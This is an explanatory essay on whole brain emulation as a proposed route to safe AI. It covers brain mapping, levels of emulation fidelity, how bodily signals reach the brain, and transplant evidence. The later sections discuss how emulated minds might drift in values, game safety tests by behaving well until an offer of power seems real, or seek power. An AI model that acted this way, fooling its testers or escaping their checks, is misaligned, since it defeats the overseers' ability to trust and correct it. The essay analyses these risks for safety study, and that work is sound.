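# Whole brain emulation as a route to safe AI, and whether it fails because minds need bodies

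## Brain emulation and the ways a mind may depend on a body

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a particular brain into software, by reproducing its internal causal workings closely enough that the copy behaves as the brain would. Science fiction usually calls this uploading. No one has done it for a human, and the most advanced work concerns worms, flies and zebrafish larvae. Some AI safety researchers have proposed emulated people as a form of trustworthy advanced AI, because a copy of a human would start with human values. An emulated person is a running emulation of one human's brain, with whatever body model its makers give it. How good that body model has to be, and whether any model could be good enough, depends on what bodies contribute to minds.

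### Copying a brain

Neurons are cells that carry electrical signals, and a human brain has tens of billions of them. They meet at synapses, tiny junctions where activity in one neuron makes the next more or less likely to fire. Learning changes the strength of these junctions. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a connectome for it in 1986. Mammalian brains are much harder to map. As of September 2025, the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, according to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

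A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how readily each one fires or how strongly it affects its neighbours. So Zanichelli and colleagues describe emulation as three steps, with mapping second. The first is recording activity in a living brain. Electrodes detect individual electrical pulses, but from a few thousand neurons at most. Optical methods make active neurons glow and can record about a million cells in a mouse, but too slowly to detect every pulse. Researchers can also use light to switch chosen neurons on or off and watch what changes, so they can learn about causes as well as correlations.

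Technicians map a brain after death, and the process destroys it. They preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. The images show little about the brain's chemistry, such as which receptors sit at a given synapse.

The last step is to run a model. Modellers write equations for the neurons and synapses, tune them until the activity matches the recordings, and test the result on recordings they held back. They can also connect the model to a simulated or robotic body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. This requires turning the model's output into movement or speech, and turning light, sound and hormones into input.

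Emulating a brain does not require a theory of how brains produce thought. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, the roadmap that gave the field most of its vocabulary, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) propose that it would be enough to have a database of low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. Not needing a theory is a large part of the method's appeal, but it also makes omissions hard to spot, because people who copy a mechanism without understanding it cannot easily predict which missing part will matter.

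### Simulation and emulation

An emulation matches a system's outputs by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation need not reproduce those causes. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent something plausible, while an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The language model can't recover what the writer left out because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

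Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, I the inputs that reach it and O(t) its output. Two rules then describe the brain:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

The rule f takes the brain's present state and inputs and gives its next state, while g turns the state into behaviour. A model with its own rules, F and G, simulates the brain if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

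No model could meet a strict version of this standard for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial error can grow until the model no longer matches the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, in which the model's errors must stay smaller than the brain's own random noise. An emulation that passes will do something the original might have done, though not exactly what the original would have done.

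Both versions of the test hold the inputs fixed. A model with a perfect copy of f will still go wrong if its input I is wrong, and much of I comes from the body.

### Degrees of success

Sandberg and Bostrom rank possible achievements in brain emulation by level. The lowest levels cover only data: a list of parts, a complete scan, and a database combining the two. Four of the higher levels matter for deciding whether an emulated person could be trusted.

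| Level | Name | What the emulation must do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Functional | Produce a good range of the basic activity typical of the species' brains, such as deep sleep and wakefulness |
| 4 | Species-generic | Produce the full range of human behaviour and learning |
| 5 | Individual | Show activity closer to the original brain's than any other brain's is, and keep most of that person's memories and skills |
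| 6a | Social role | Fill a particular social role, such as performing every task in an ordinary job |

At the limit of level 6a, an emulation would pass what Sandberg and Bostrom call a personalised Turing test. People who knew the original person would be unable to tell whether an answer came from that person or from the emulation.

These criteria are looser than they look. Level 5 requires only that a copy resemble the original more than it resembles anyone else, so a copy of a cautious woman that had lost much of her fear might still pass. Level 6a tests only behaviour, so a sufficiently good simulation could pass it, at least until someone asked about the equivalent of the unwritten memory. No level mentions motives or values, which the safety proposal relies on.

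Two further levels, 6b and 6c, concern whether the emulation is conscious and whether it is the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom leave both aside and hold that the levels up to 6a require no strong metaphysical assumptions. They do assume that accurate behaviour requires simulating only the brain and some parts of the body, a biological assumption they call brain-centredness.

### How a body reaches a brain

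Interoception is the brain's sensing of the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, breathing, hunger and temperature. *The Coding Logic of Interoception* (Wang and Chang, 2023) describes two main routes for these signals.

The body signals the brain partly through nerves from the organs, including the vagus nerve, which serves the heart, lungs and gut. Some nerve endings respond to stretch, as when the stomach fills. Others receive signals from specialised cells. For instance, cells in the carotid body, a small organ in the neck, activate nearby nerve fibres when oxygen in the arterial blood runs low.

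The other route from the body to the brain is the blood. Cells in the gut lining release hormones in response to particular nutrients, and immune cells release signalling molecules when they detect an infection. Some neurons in the brain sense the blood's composition directly. Many of these chemicals are neuromodulators, which change how neurons respond, often far from where the chemicals are released.

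A body model would have to reproduce how the body times and combines its signals to the brain. Wang and Chang point out that a single meal stretches the gut in several places and changes nutrient levels over hours, and that the brain receives this information through many parallel signals arriving at different times. The body also combines some signals before they reach the brain. For example, low oxygen and low blood sugar together excite the cells of the carotid body more than the sum of their separate effects. If the body model left out such cells, the brain model would receive signals that no real body would send.

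Posture and movement provide a third source of input, through receptors in the muscles and joints and the balance organs of the inner ear. *Pressing the Flesh* (Clark, 2008), a philosophy paper, discusses the example of a plane taking off. The plane's nose seems to rise in the passenger's field of view, although it stays in the same place there because passenger and cabin tilt together. The balance organs register the tilt, and their signal changes what the passenger sees.

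Moving the body also affects what the brain learns about the outside world through the senses. People judge distance partly by moving their heads, because near objects then shift more than far ones. A camera feed that ignored the emulated person's head movements would deprive them of that information. They need a closed loop, in which the brain model moves a body and the movement changes what the brain model senses next. Interoception also works in a loop, in which the brain adjusts the heart and lungs and then senses the result.

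### Three claims about embodiment

People who say that minds are embodied may mean that bodies shaped brains during development, that bodily signals affect the brain from moment to moment, or that the body is part of the mind. People often cite evidence for one claim to support another, but the claims have very different consequences for a copy made from an adult brain.

Good evidence supports the developmental claim. *Sleep as a driver of pre- and postnatal brain development* reviews the idea, studied mostly in newborn rats, that limb twitches in the womb supply the stimulation the brain uses to build its maps of the body. In humans, *Obtaining and maintaining cortical hand representation as evidenced from acquired and congenital handlessness* (Wesselink, van den Heiligenberg and colleagues, 2019) compared 18 people who had lost a hand with 13 who were born without one. The researchers scanned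 participants' brains while they tried to move individual fingers of the missing hand. In two-handed people, each finger produces its own pattern of activity in the part of the cortex that handles touch, and neighbouring fingers produce the most similar patterns. The researchers scored how closely each participant matched this arrangement, with 1 as a perfect match. The amputees averaged 0.75, about the same as two-handed people, after an average of 18 years without the hand. Those born without it averaged 0.29, and their brain activity did not differ reliably from one missing finger to another.

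Someone who never had a hand may not know how to move its fingers, so Wesselink and colleagues also had everyone move the hand they did have. In two-handed people, this also activates the finger map of the opposite hand. The people born without a hand again showed a weaker pattern than the amputees.

Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, scanned three adults before an arm amputation and for up to five years afterwards. They trained a program to recognise which finger a participant was moving, using only scans from before surgery, and tested it on movements of the phantom hand. It was right about 90 percent of the time for two participants, at six and eighteen months. For the third, whose hand control had been poor even before surgery, it was right 67 percent of the time at five years. The brain's map of the lips did not spread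 into the hand area, contrary to what older theories had predicted.

So a body seems necessary for building the map but far less necessary for keeping it. A copy of an adult brain would inherit the finished map even if the copy had no hand. The developmental claim could therefore be true and still be no obstacle to copying adults, though it would be a serious problem for anyone hoping to grow a humanlike mind from scratch without a body. It is less clear how far the finding extends, because Schone and colleagues had only three participants, and two of them had lost some finger-specific detail by their last scan. Amputees also keep their heart, gut and bloodstream, so we can infer little from a lasting finger map about whether patience or affection would last without those.

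The claim about moment-to-moment signals is that the mind depends on the body causally, through signals that something else could in principle supply. If that is the body's only role, an emulated person needs a good enough source of signals, and the remaining questions are practical, such as which signals are needed and how accurate and responsive they must be. Poor signals would first disturb temporary states such as anger or hunger. Lasting traits such as honesty should be better protected, because much of what sustains them is presumably in the copied brain. But a human emulation also has to learn, and over months of distorted input, a disturbed state could turn into a permanent change in the person's traits.

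Constitutive dependence is stronger. It means the body is part of the mind, so no substitute for the body's signals would be enough. *Embodied Cognition*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the distinction with a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both make the scone rise, but only the baking powder is part of the scone. Those who hold the constitutive view think the body is like the baking powder. The philosopher Ned Block has objected that they mistake a cause of experience for a constituent of it.

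If the constitutive view is right, a scan of the brain captures only part of the person. In the earlier notation, the body belongs in the state x rather than the inputs I. How bad this is for emulation depends on what counts as a body. Clark tentatively suggests that the body is whatever plays a certain role in organising the whole system. On that account, a detailed enough artificial body might qualify, so emulation would be harder but still possible. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, hold instead that consciousness requires a living body, which software does not have. But the safety proposal depends on conduct rather than experience. An emulated person might lack all experience and still make the choices the original would have made, if its brain model received the right signals.

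## Why emulated people have been proposed as safe advanced AI

An AI system with goals will change the world to achieve them, and a more capable system can change it more. Many AI safety researchers fear that most goals would be fatal to people if pursued far enough, and that nobody knows how to specify safe ones. Copying a person would avoid the need to specify goals. A faithful copy of a kind person would be kind for the same reasons as the original, even if nobody could explain what kindness is.

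### A known quantity with a head start

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon argues that emulated people would be a relatively known quantity compared with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. Society could therefore prepare many of the safeguards before the technology existed. Emulated people would not necessarily be safe, however, and Salamon illustrates the drawbacks of human values with a picture of marching soldiers.

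Emulated people would also be easier to test than ordinary ones. Their makers could save a brain state, put the person through a trial, then restart from the saved state and try something else. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how this might produce workers with dependable loyalties. Testers would give the copies psychological tests, stage situations for them and observe their software directly. They could then make any number of copies from a state they trusted, and delete each one before experience changed its values. The plan requires people who would accept deletion, and Shulman thinks some would, either because they saw the other copies as continuing their own lives or because they put a cause above their own survival, as some soldiers do.

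To show what speed could add, Salamon imagines an arms race in which one side is four years ahead, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. Suppose the leader develops emulation first and has enough hardware to run people a thousand times faster than life. The lead then becomes

4 years × 1,000 = 4,000 years

of working time in which to design more careful safety measures. At a hundredfold speed-up it would still be 400 years. The organiser of *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion of the researcher David Dalrymple's plan to upload humans before 2040, sees the same attraction. Instead of making alignment researchers (people who work on giving AI acceptable goals) more productive, one could simply run them faster.

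The emulated researchers would have 4,000 years to think, but they would still have to wait for anything outside the emulation. A month-long AI training run would seem to them to take about 83 years, and they could do only 48 such runs in a row during the four-year lead. Salamon counts the computers' relative slowness as a benefit, because the researchers would find it easier to keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with. Even so, the speed-up would presumably help much more with proofs and designs than with trial and error.

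If the same emulated people did all the work, they would have to keep their values and their sanity for some fifty lifetimes. Their makers could protect those values by repeatedly restarting them from saved states, but each copy would lack whatever the last one had learned and not written down. Relearning it would use up some of the time that the speed-up was supposed to provide.

Salamon regards emulation as a temporary stage. If human researchers can build AGI, emulated ones can build it sooner, so the period of emulation ends either in AGI or in a lasting halt to research. The emulated people may also change, since someone could try out edits to a brain and copy whichever version worked best. Salamon warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast".

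Shulman explains why people might make such edits despite the danger. If anyone can copy a worker for the price of computing power, competition will push wages down towards that price. A group with even a modest advantage in productivity can outbid the others for hardware, which puts the others under pressure to adopt any change that raises output, including changes that risk insanity or altered values. Regularly replacing workers with copies from saved states would keep their values stable, but Shulman points out that identical, loyal copies could serve a permanent dictatorship as well as a liberal democracy.

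Salamon still thinks emulation would probably improve the odds of a good outcome. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Patrick Mineault and others, makes a similar comparison. Emulated people might inherit aggression and a desire for power, and ordinary people might struggle to anticipate minds much faster than their own. But emulation would still be an improvement if it were safer than the other routes to general AI.

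### Loyalty to the original

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, presents a more recent argument, which involves running a faster copy of the author's own brain. The copy and the original would care about the same family, friends and unsolved problems, and the author expects that neither would turn against the other. If so, a more capable mind can be aligned with a less capable one. The author suspects that emulation is essentially the only way to achieve this.

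The post divides the idea into two claims. Weak upload sufficiency is the claim that a typical emulated person would care at least a little about the original and, if they gained control of the world, would protect the original and try to give them a good life. Strong upload sufficiency is the claim that near-perfect alignment is possible, with the emulated person acting on the original's wishes and giving their own welfare no special weight. The author is confident of the weak claim and thinks the strong one is approximately true of some humans but not all. Even for those people it might not stay true, because the author expects the copy and the original to diverge without deliberate countermeasures, until often only the weak claim is true.

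Both claims rest mainly on introspection. One reader replied that their values had changed over the past ten years, and that a much faster copy of them would presumably diverge sooner. The author answered that people usually endorse such changes. The reader thought this was mostly a tautology, since people judge their old values by their new ones.

Neither claim guarantees much to anyone except the original. An emulated person who protected one human and neglected everyone else would satisfy even the strong version. The author accepts this and wants to align each emulated person with one human rather than with "human values". Everyone else's safety then depends on which people the makers copy and how many.

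### Cheaper copies trained on brain data

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on emerging technologies, has tried to turn these ideas into a research programme. Its *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes emulation as a way to get software "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". It attaches three conditions: AGI must not arrive too soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation considerably, and that effort must not create other serious risks. In *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, Rao (2024) reports that one working group at a second workshop in May 2024 thought emulation could produce superhuman beings that were "aligned by default".

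Both workshops considered a cheaper method, which participants called lo-fi emulation. Researchers would record an animal's behaviour, its brain activity or both, and train a machine-learning model to reproduce them without working out every circuit. In 2023, one team proposed filming a mouse throughout its life and inferring an artificial neural network that would behave like it. The team would then scan the mouse's connectome as a check, and compare how the mouse and the model reacted to new tasks. The 2024 participants guessed that a lo-fi human emulation would cost $1–2 billion, against $2–4 billion for a detailed one.

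*NeuroAI for AI Safety* proposes a similar approach called embodied digital twins, which would model a person's brain, body and behaviour at a coarse level. Researchers would train a model on brain recordings and behaviour, give it control of a virtual body, and train it further in a virtual environment. As a precedent, researchers trained an artificial neural network to move a simulated rat's body in imitation of real rats, and the network's activity came to resemble activity in the movement circuits of the real rats' brains.

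The body matters in this approach, but mainly as something that moves and perceives. The review's plan for virtual bodies covers bones, muscles, joints, sight, hearing, touch and smell, but leaves out the heart, the gut and the blood. That may be enough for a rat that has to run and reach, but the omission matters much more if the aim is to copy a person's motives.

Lo-fi emulation also weakens the original reason for trust. A model trained to match recordings may do so without reproducing the mechanisms behind them, which makes it closer to a simulation than an emulation. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* discusses a version of this worry from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares such a model to an alien actress. The model's task is harder than the brain's, because it has to work out how likely each possible action is, while the brain only has to produce one. Training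 a model to predict a human very well might therefore produce something cleverer than the human, possibly with goals of its own.

The post accepts the argument but suggests a way round it. Trainers would give the model recordings from the person's brain, which would make the person's next action much easier to predict. As training went on, they would supply older and older recordings, so that the model had to work forward from an earlier brain state instead of reading off a decision the person had already made. They would also start with an untrained network, because a large existing model might be much smarter than the human from the outset. This is a plan for an experiment, and its success depends on how well the trained model handles situations missing from its training data.

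### Five premises

For either kind of emulation, the case for safety rests on five premises.

1. The copy starts with the original's values.
2. It keeps those values over long periods, at high speed and in many copies.
3. Other people can check this before they give it power.
4. The original was trustworthy.
5. The technology arrives in time to matter.

Most supporters focus on the first. At the 2024 workshop, for instance, Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford argued that a successful emulation would share the values of biological humans, so nobody would need to specify them. Salamon and Shulman give more attention to the second and third.

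The fifth premise is about engineering and competition, and the need for a body affects it only by adding engineering work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treats emulation as an alternative route to AGI, independent of progress in machine learning. That description fits the older plan of detailed brain scanning better than lo-fi emulation, which relies on machine learning throughout.

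### Where the body could break the argument

Even if a scan captured the brain perfectly, premise 1 could fail, either because the body is part of the mind or because values stored in the brain have no effect without the right signals. For example, someone's pity might depend partly on a tightening in the chest at the sight of suffering. Without that signal, an emulation of that person might recognise that someone was in pain but feel little urge to help. If the signal were only an input to the mind, a better model of the body would fix this. In a profile of the field, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours raises a more general doubt about whether human motives would last in an environment as strange as a computer.

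Premise 2 is at risk because a faulty body model could gradually change emulated people's traits as they learn. Restarting from a saved state would undo the changes, but the restarted person would return to the same faulty body model. Extra copies would not help much if they all had the same body model, because they might take the effects of its faults for normal. Avramidou is more hopeful, arguing that how an emulated person's values drift depends on their environment, which people can improve. The body model is part of that environment, so its makers would need to know which bodily signals keep values steady.

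As for premise 3, a test in a comfortable virtual office would reveal little about how someone behaves when frightened, exhausted or humiliated. Those are the conditions in which an inaccurate body seems most likely to matter and testers are least likely to have watched the original. The body model's owners could also lower the simulated hormones of stress or anger during testing and raise them afterwards. A test result would apply only to the combination of brain and body model that the testers used.

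### Trusting a human with power

A perfect copy of an untrustworthy person would meet the first three premises and still be dangerous. Rao's report lists solving alignment as one benefit of detailed emulation, on the grounds that good enough copies of humans are aligned with humans. But the essay *3. Uploading* points out that uploads would not be aligned with humans, or even with one another, because humans are not aligned with one another.

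Readers of *Alignment as uploading with more steps* raised the same objection. One described a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and also worried about otherwise decent people who want strict control over how others live. This reader thought that giving either kind of person an AI perfectly aligned with them could threaten humanity. Another reader worried less about character than about large differences in power, which have led to abuse throughout history and which uploading would allow to grow larger than ever before. An owner could mistreat emulated people on a private server without anyone knowing, and the victims could not rise up as the citizens of a state can.

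These readers argued from history and personal acquaintance, and nobody has evidence about power on this scale. But the worry applies even if the person emulated is good. Voters, courts and colleagues restrain powerful people, and old age eventually removes them. Someone who could think a thousand times faster than a judge, make loyal copies and never age would escape many of these limits. A good record in an ordinary job or a happy family is therefore weak evidence of how a person would behave in that position.

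The usual reply is that society could choose carefully whom to emulate. Shulman recommends selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulated people for benevolence. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes starting with more than ten people once the technology has been well tested, and eventually including perhaps everyone. If a few turned out to be ruthless, the others would band together and enforce norms, as people do now. That seems reasonable as long as no member of the group has far more copies or much faster hardware than the rest. Selection is also political. The author suggested choosing the first candidates for their philosophical competence, and a reader objected that this would over-represent atheists and that many people would therefore oppose the plan.

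Testing is the stronger part of the reply, because emulation would allow trials that no employer or electorate can run. Testers could give an emulation what looked like absolute power, watch what it did, and then restore its saved state. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company doing this to an emulation called Emma. The company repeatedly tricks Emma into believing that she has escaped into the real world, and offers her apparent chances to copy herself, rewrite her goals or kill her enemies. Whenever she chooses badly, the engineers erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. This stage alone takes about ten million years of her subjective time before she is ready for limited release.

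Bradley and Saad use the story to argue that aligning a being like Emma could easily involve grave wrongs, including deceiving her, brainwashing her and making her suffer. The story also shows how far testing can move from the original proposal. Emma begins as an average of thousands of people's brain scans, so there is no single original whose character could be evidence of hers, and her good behaviour at the end is largely the result of engineers editing her. A company that tested and selected candidates without editing them would avoid that problem, but its tests could still be unreliable. Restoring a saved state would erase a candidate's memory of earlier trials, but not what the original knew before the scan. A candidate who remembered reading about such trials could suspect that any sudden offer of power was another one, and behave well until convinced that it was real.

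### How faithful a copy the safety case needs

Selecting a trustworthy person to emulate helps only if that person's trustworthiness survives the copying. Level 4 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, the species-generic emulation, is therefore not a sufficient standard, because such an emulation could have a quite different character from the volunteer's. The embodied Turing test, which *NeuroAI for AI Safety* discusses as a measure of success, has the same limit. A virtual beaver passes if observers cannot distinguish its behaviour from that of real beavers. A human version of the test would establish that the emulation behaved like a human, but an emulation with a tyrant's character could also pass.

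The safety case therefore requires at least level 5, an emulation of the individual. It also requires value fidelity, the degree to which an emulated person's motives and choices match those the original would have had in the same situation. A copy with poor value fidelity might remember every promise the original made but no longer care about keeping them.

Reaching level 6a, at which the copy can fill a social role, would not establish this, even if friends of the original could not tell the two apart. Friends mostly see people in ordinary situations, where habit, manners and the risk of being caught make honest and dishonest people behave in much the same way. The situations that matter for safety are rare, such as a chance to seize control unseen or an order to do something terrible. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* draws a comparison with self-driving cars, which can fail unexpectedly when their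 training data includes too few rare but critical situations. Recordings of a volunteer's daily life would contain almost no examples of how that person handles unchecked power. A lo-fi model would have to extrapolate from everything else the volunteer did, while a detailed emulation would have to rely on the copied mechanisms and on a body model that fed them the right signals at that moment.

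## The view that the body can be replaced

Few supporters of emulation expect to run a brain without any body. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) includes "an adequate virtual or real embodiment" in its definition of the technology, and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* expects an emulated human brain to have a virtual body. These supporters claim that an emulated person could do without the original body, and that the substitute could be much cruder than the copy of the brain. Brain-centredness, the assumption that only the brain and some parts of the body need simulating, is a version of this claim. If the claim is true, a good brain scan and a modest body model would be enough for premise 1 to hold, that the copy starts with the original's values.

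### Adequate and convincing bodies

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish two standards for a virtual body and its surroundings. With an adequate body, the emulation gets the signals it needs to work and do things. A convincing body is one that the emulated person could hardly tell from the original, if at all. Early emulations would need only an adequate body, but they would need it soon, because people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days.

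To estimate the computing cost of muscles, Sandberg and Bostrom started from a detailed model of 30 muscles in the upper limb, which took a single processor 240 seconds per frame of animation. A human has about 600 muscles, so they multiplied by 20 and arrived at a cost on the order of 100 TFLOPS, or a hundred trillion arithmetic operations per second. They put the processor's speed at a few billion operations per second. If it was three billion, each frame of the whole body would take

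240 × 3 billion × 20 ≈ 14 trillion operations.

That comes to 100 TFLOPS at seven frames per second and about 430 at thirty. A handful of modern graphics processors could supply this. Simpler models that treat the bones as rigid already ran on an ordinary workstation in 2008. The tools have improved since then. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* describes a physics engine for skeletons, muscles and tendons that lets researchers train whole virtual animals on graphics processors.

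Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that body chemistry involves 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, whose levels mostly take at least a second to change. Neurons change in milliseconds, so simulating the chemistry should add little to the computing load. An early simulated body could be simpler still. Medical models of blood oxygen might be enough to make exertion affect the brain realistically, and similarly simple models of nutrients and hormones could produce hunger and relieve it. The task would grow if the model had to include protein interactions, which may number 650,000 in humans.

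The spinal cord has only about 13.5 million neurons, but it learns, so an emulation without the original cord would lose some of the person's control over movement. It might adapt to a generic cord, though Sandberg and Bostrom think this could mean months of virtual paralysis from the emulated person's point of view. They think a video game engine would be adequate for simulating the surroundings. A world convincing to all the senses would take several hundred TFLOPS, a tiny fraction of what the brain model would need. They conclude that the body "does not appear to pose a major bottleneck".

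That conclusion has held up well for muscles, bones and scenery. But it concerns how much computation a body model needs, and is little help in finding out which signals the model must send. Neither standard meets the needs of the safety proposal. An adequate body lets the emulation act, but perhaps quite differently from the original. A convincing body only has to feel right, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that most of the body's chemical signals go unnoticed until they cause something like hunger or thirst. An emulated person could therefore feel at home in a body that lacked some hormone on which their patience depended.

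The relaxed standard also suits short trials better than it suits premise 2, which requires values to last for long periods. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that long-term mental well-being may require convincing surroundings, and under the safety proposal emulated people would work for what they experience as centuries or millennia. Brain-centredness also remains untested in humans, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat whether an emulation must include the whole body as an open empirical question.

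### States and traits

People who hope to preserve the brains of the dead so that future technology can revive them have developed a more general argument that the body is replaceable. It relies on the difference between passing states and lasting traits. Cicero drew this distinction in 45 BC, when he observed that being prone to anger is different from being angry.

According to this argument, a person's identity lies in long-term memories and traits. People keep both when they lose or replace organs outside the brain, but brain damage can destroy either. The other organs must therefore affect how the brain expresses a person's character without storing it. For example, thyroid failure can cause depression and memory problems, which hormone tablets often relieve. The tablets could not restore a patient's cheerfulness if the thyroid had stored it.

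*Why embodiment does not make mind copying impossible*, a blog post responding to the neuroscientist Anil Seth, argues that for every part of the body except the brain, someone has lost that part and remained mentally the same person. Its examples include people with severed spinal cords, and ulcer patients whose surgeons cut the vagus nerve's branches to the stomach. The post accepts that a brain has strong expectations about its body, so a copy would need a similar body, but it says the copy could use a substitute nervous system that sent similar signals.

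A reader objected that these people's brains had already learned from the body parts they lost, and that people born without those parts would be a better test. But a brain copied from an adult would also have learned from a body, like the brains of the amputees who kept their finger maps.

A harder case is someone born with a pancreas that makes slightly too much insulin, who becomes irritable after a few hours without food. Friends may see this lifelong irritability as part of the person's character, yet a new pancreas might remove it. Defenders of the argument classify it as a long-lasting state because it is reversible, and expect that most people would welcome the change. That is reasonable, but the argument can become circular if defenders respond to any change in character after an organ replacement by saying that only a state has changed. To avoid this, researchers would have to decide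 in advance what counts as a trait, then measure it before and after the replacement.

### Evidence from organ transplants

Transplants come closest to such a test, and the results vary greatly with the method. In a 1992 study from Vienna, whose abstract appears in Discover's *Can Getting a Heart Transplant Change Your Personality?*, researchers interviewed 47 people with new hearts. 79 percent said their personality had not changed, 15 percent said it had changed because of the life-threatening experience, and 6 percent, or three people, attributed a change to the new heart. The researchers suspected denial among those who reported no change, because many of them ridiculed the question or quickly changed the subject, but they could equally have reacted that way because they found the question silly.

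*Personality Changes Associated with Organ Transplants* (2024) reports almost the opposite result from an online survey of 47 American transplant recipients, 89 percent of whom described some change of personality. But the researchers recruited mostly through Facebook support groups and told people what the study was about, which probably attracted those who had noticed changes. They also counted changed tastes in food, music and colours as changes of personality. The figure was 91 percent for the 23 heart recipients and 88 percent for the 24 recipients of other organs. This similarity suggests that the changes had shared causes, such as serious illness, surgery or medication, and had little to do with the heart itself.

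Neither study used a standard personality test, but *Biopsychosocial Effects of Donor Traits on Heart Transplant Recipients* (Hou, 2024) did. Its 19-item questionnaire covered extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism. Twelve recipients in Taiwan rated their current personality and their personality before the transplant as they remembered it, and seven families did the same for their relatives. Neither set of ratings showed a significant change, but in interviews some recipients described becoming more patient or thoughtful, and one recalled constantly flying into rages before the operation. With only twelve recipients, the questionnaire could have missed a moderate change, and people's memories of their former character may be unreliable.

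Even a well-run study with this kind of questionnaire might reveal little about where traits are stored. *Personality Traits in Patients with Neuroepithelial Tumors* found no significant change in the same five traits after surgeons removed tumours from patients' brains. If stable scores proved that a removed part had stored no personality, they would also prove that some brain tissue stores none. The surgeons may have spared the tissue that stores these traits, or the questionnaires may be too blunt to detect a change.

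Some people have drawn a much stronger conclusion from transplants, that hearts carry memories. *Changes in heart transplant recipients that parallel the personalities of their donors* (Pearsall, Schwartz and Russek, 2000) reported similarities between ten recipients and their donors, based on interviews with the recipients and with friends and families on both sides. If hearts did store memories, a brain scan would miss part of the person. *Post-Heart Transplant Changes and Perceived Donor-Recipient Correspondences* (Nigrelli, Lo Monaco and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the literature and found that it does not support the transfer of memory, personality or identity. Some recipients already knew about their donors, and they and the donors' families may have looked for resemblances. The review also found that studies of heart recipients generally lacked measurements from before the operation.

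There is no good evidence that organs store character, and only weak evidence that replacing them leaves character completely unchanged. A transplant also replaces one living human organ with another, so it can show that the organ need not be the original, but not that a simple computer model of it would be good enough.

### Whether needing a body only raises the price

Many supporters accept that an emulation needs a body model but say this only makes it more expensive. They argue that anyone who could emulate the cortex would probably have learned to emulate glands and nerves long before. *To WBE or Not To WBE* (The Astounding Analog Companion, 2018) suggests that modellers could leave out a bodily signal, see what happened, and add it if it proved essential. Many people live without sight or hearing, and a virtual person with no need to eat might be better off without hunger. Enthusiasts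 expect adding such signals to be fairly easy, because what happens inside the brain is much more complicated than the signals that enter and leave it.

This is a good answer if the mind depends on the body only causally, but some effects of a missing signal would be hard to detect. Modellers would notice blindness at once, whereas a missing signal that slowly made someone callous might take months to have an effect, and longer for anyone to notice. Signals may also compensate for one another, so modellers could not safely test them one at a time. Even 20 signals, each present or absent, would give 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. Modellers would not need to try them all, but much of the cost would come from experiments on people rather than from computing.

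The price of a body could also affect safety directly. If emulated workers compete for hardware as Shulman describes, their owners will be tempted to use the cheapest body that keeps the workers productive, regardless of how it affects the workers' values.

A related argument concerns the differences between people. If differences between bodies explain very little of the variation in character, makers could give everybody the same standard body and still produce close copies. A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose that a person's score on some trait is the sum of a contribution from the brain and an independent contribution from the body, and that the body accounts for 4 percent of the variance between people. The standard deviation of the body's contribution is then

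√0.04 = 0.2

of the standard deviation of the trait. Giving people an average body would typically move their scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which their friends might not notice. The 4 percent is only an illustration, and the transplant studies are too crude to supply a real figure.

This argument supports using a standard body, but not a poor one. Blood oxygen explains almost none of the difference in character between healthy people, because they all have about the same amount. Yet anyone deprived of it soon loses their judgement, and then consciousness. Variation among people with working bodies is therefore very weak evidence of what would happen to someone whose body was unlike any of theirs.

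### Replacing every input at once

The medical cases also involve losing only one connection between brain and body at a time. Someone with a severed spinal cord still has a vagus nerve, someone without the vagus branches to the stomach still has a spinal cord, and both still have hormones in their blood. Each loss may be tolerable only because other routes carry some of the same information. Nobody has had every bodily input replaced at once, as an emulated person would.

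The new inputs would also have to match the old brain. When surgeons redirect part of a healthy nerve to do the work of a damaged one, patients can learn to use the new connection, partly because they can check it against senses that still work normally. An emulated person might have no normal senses to check against.

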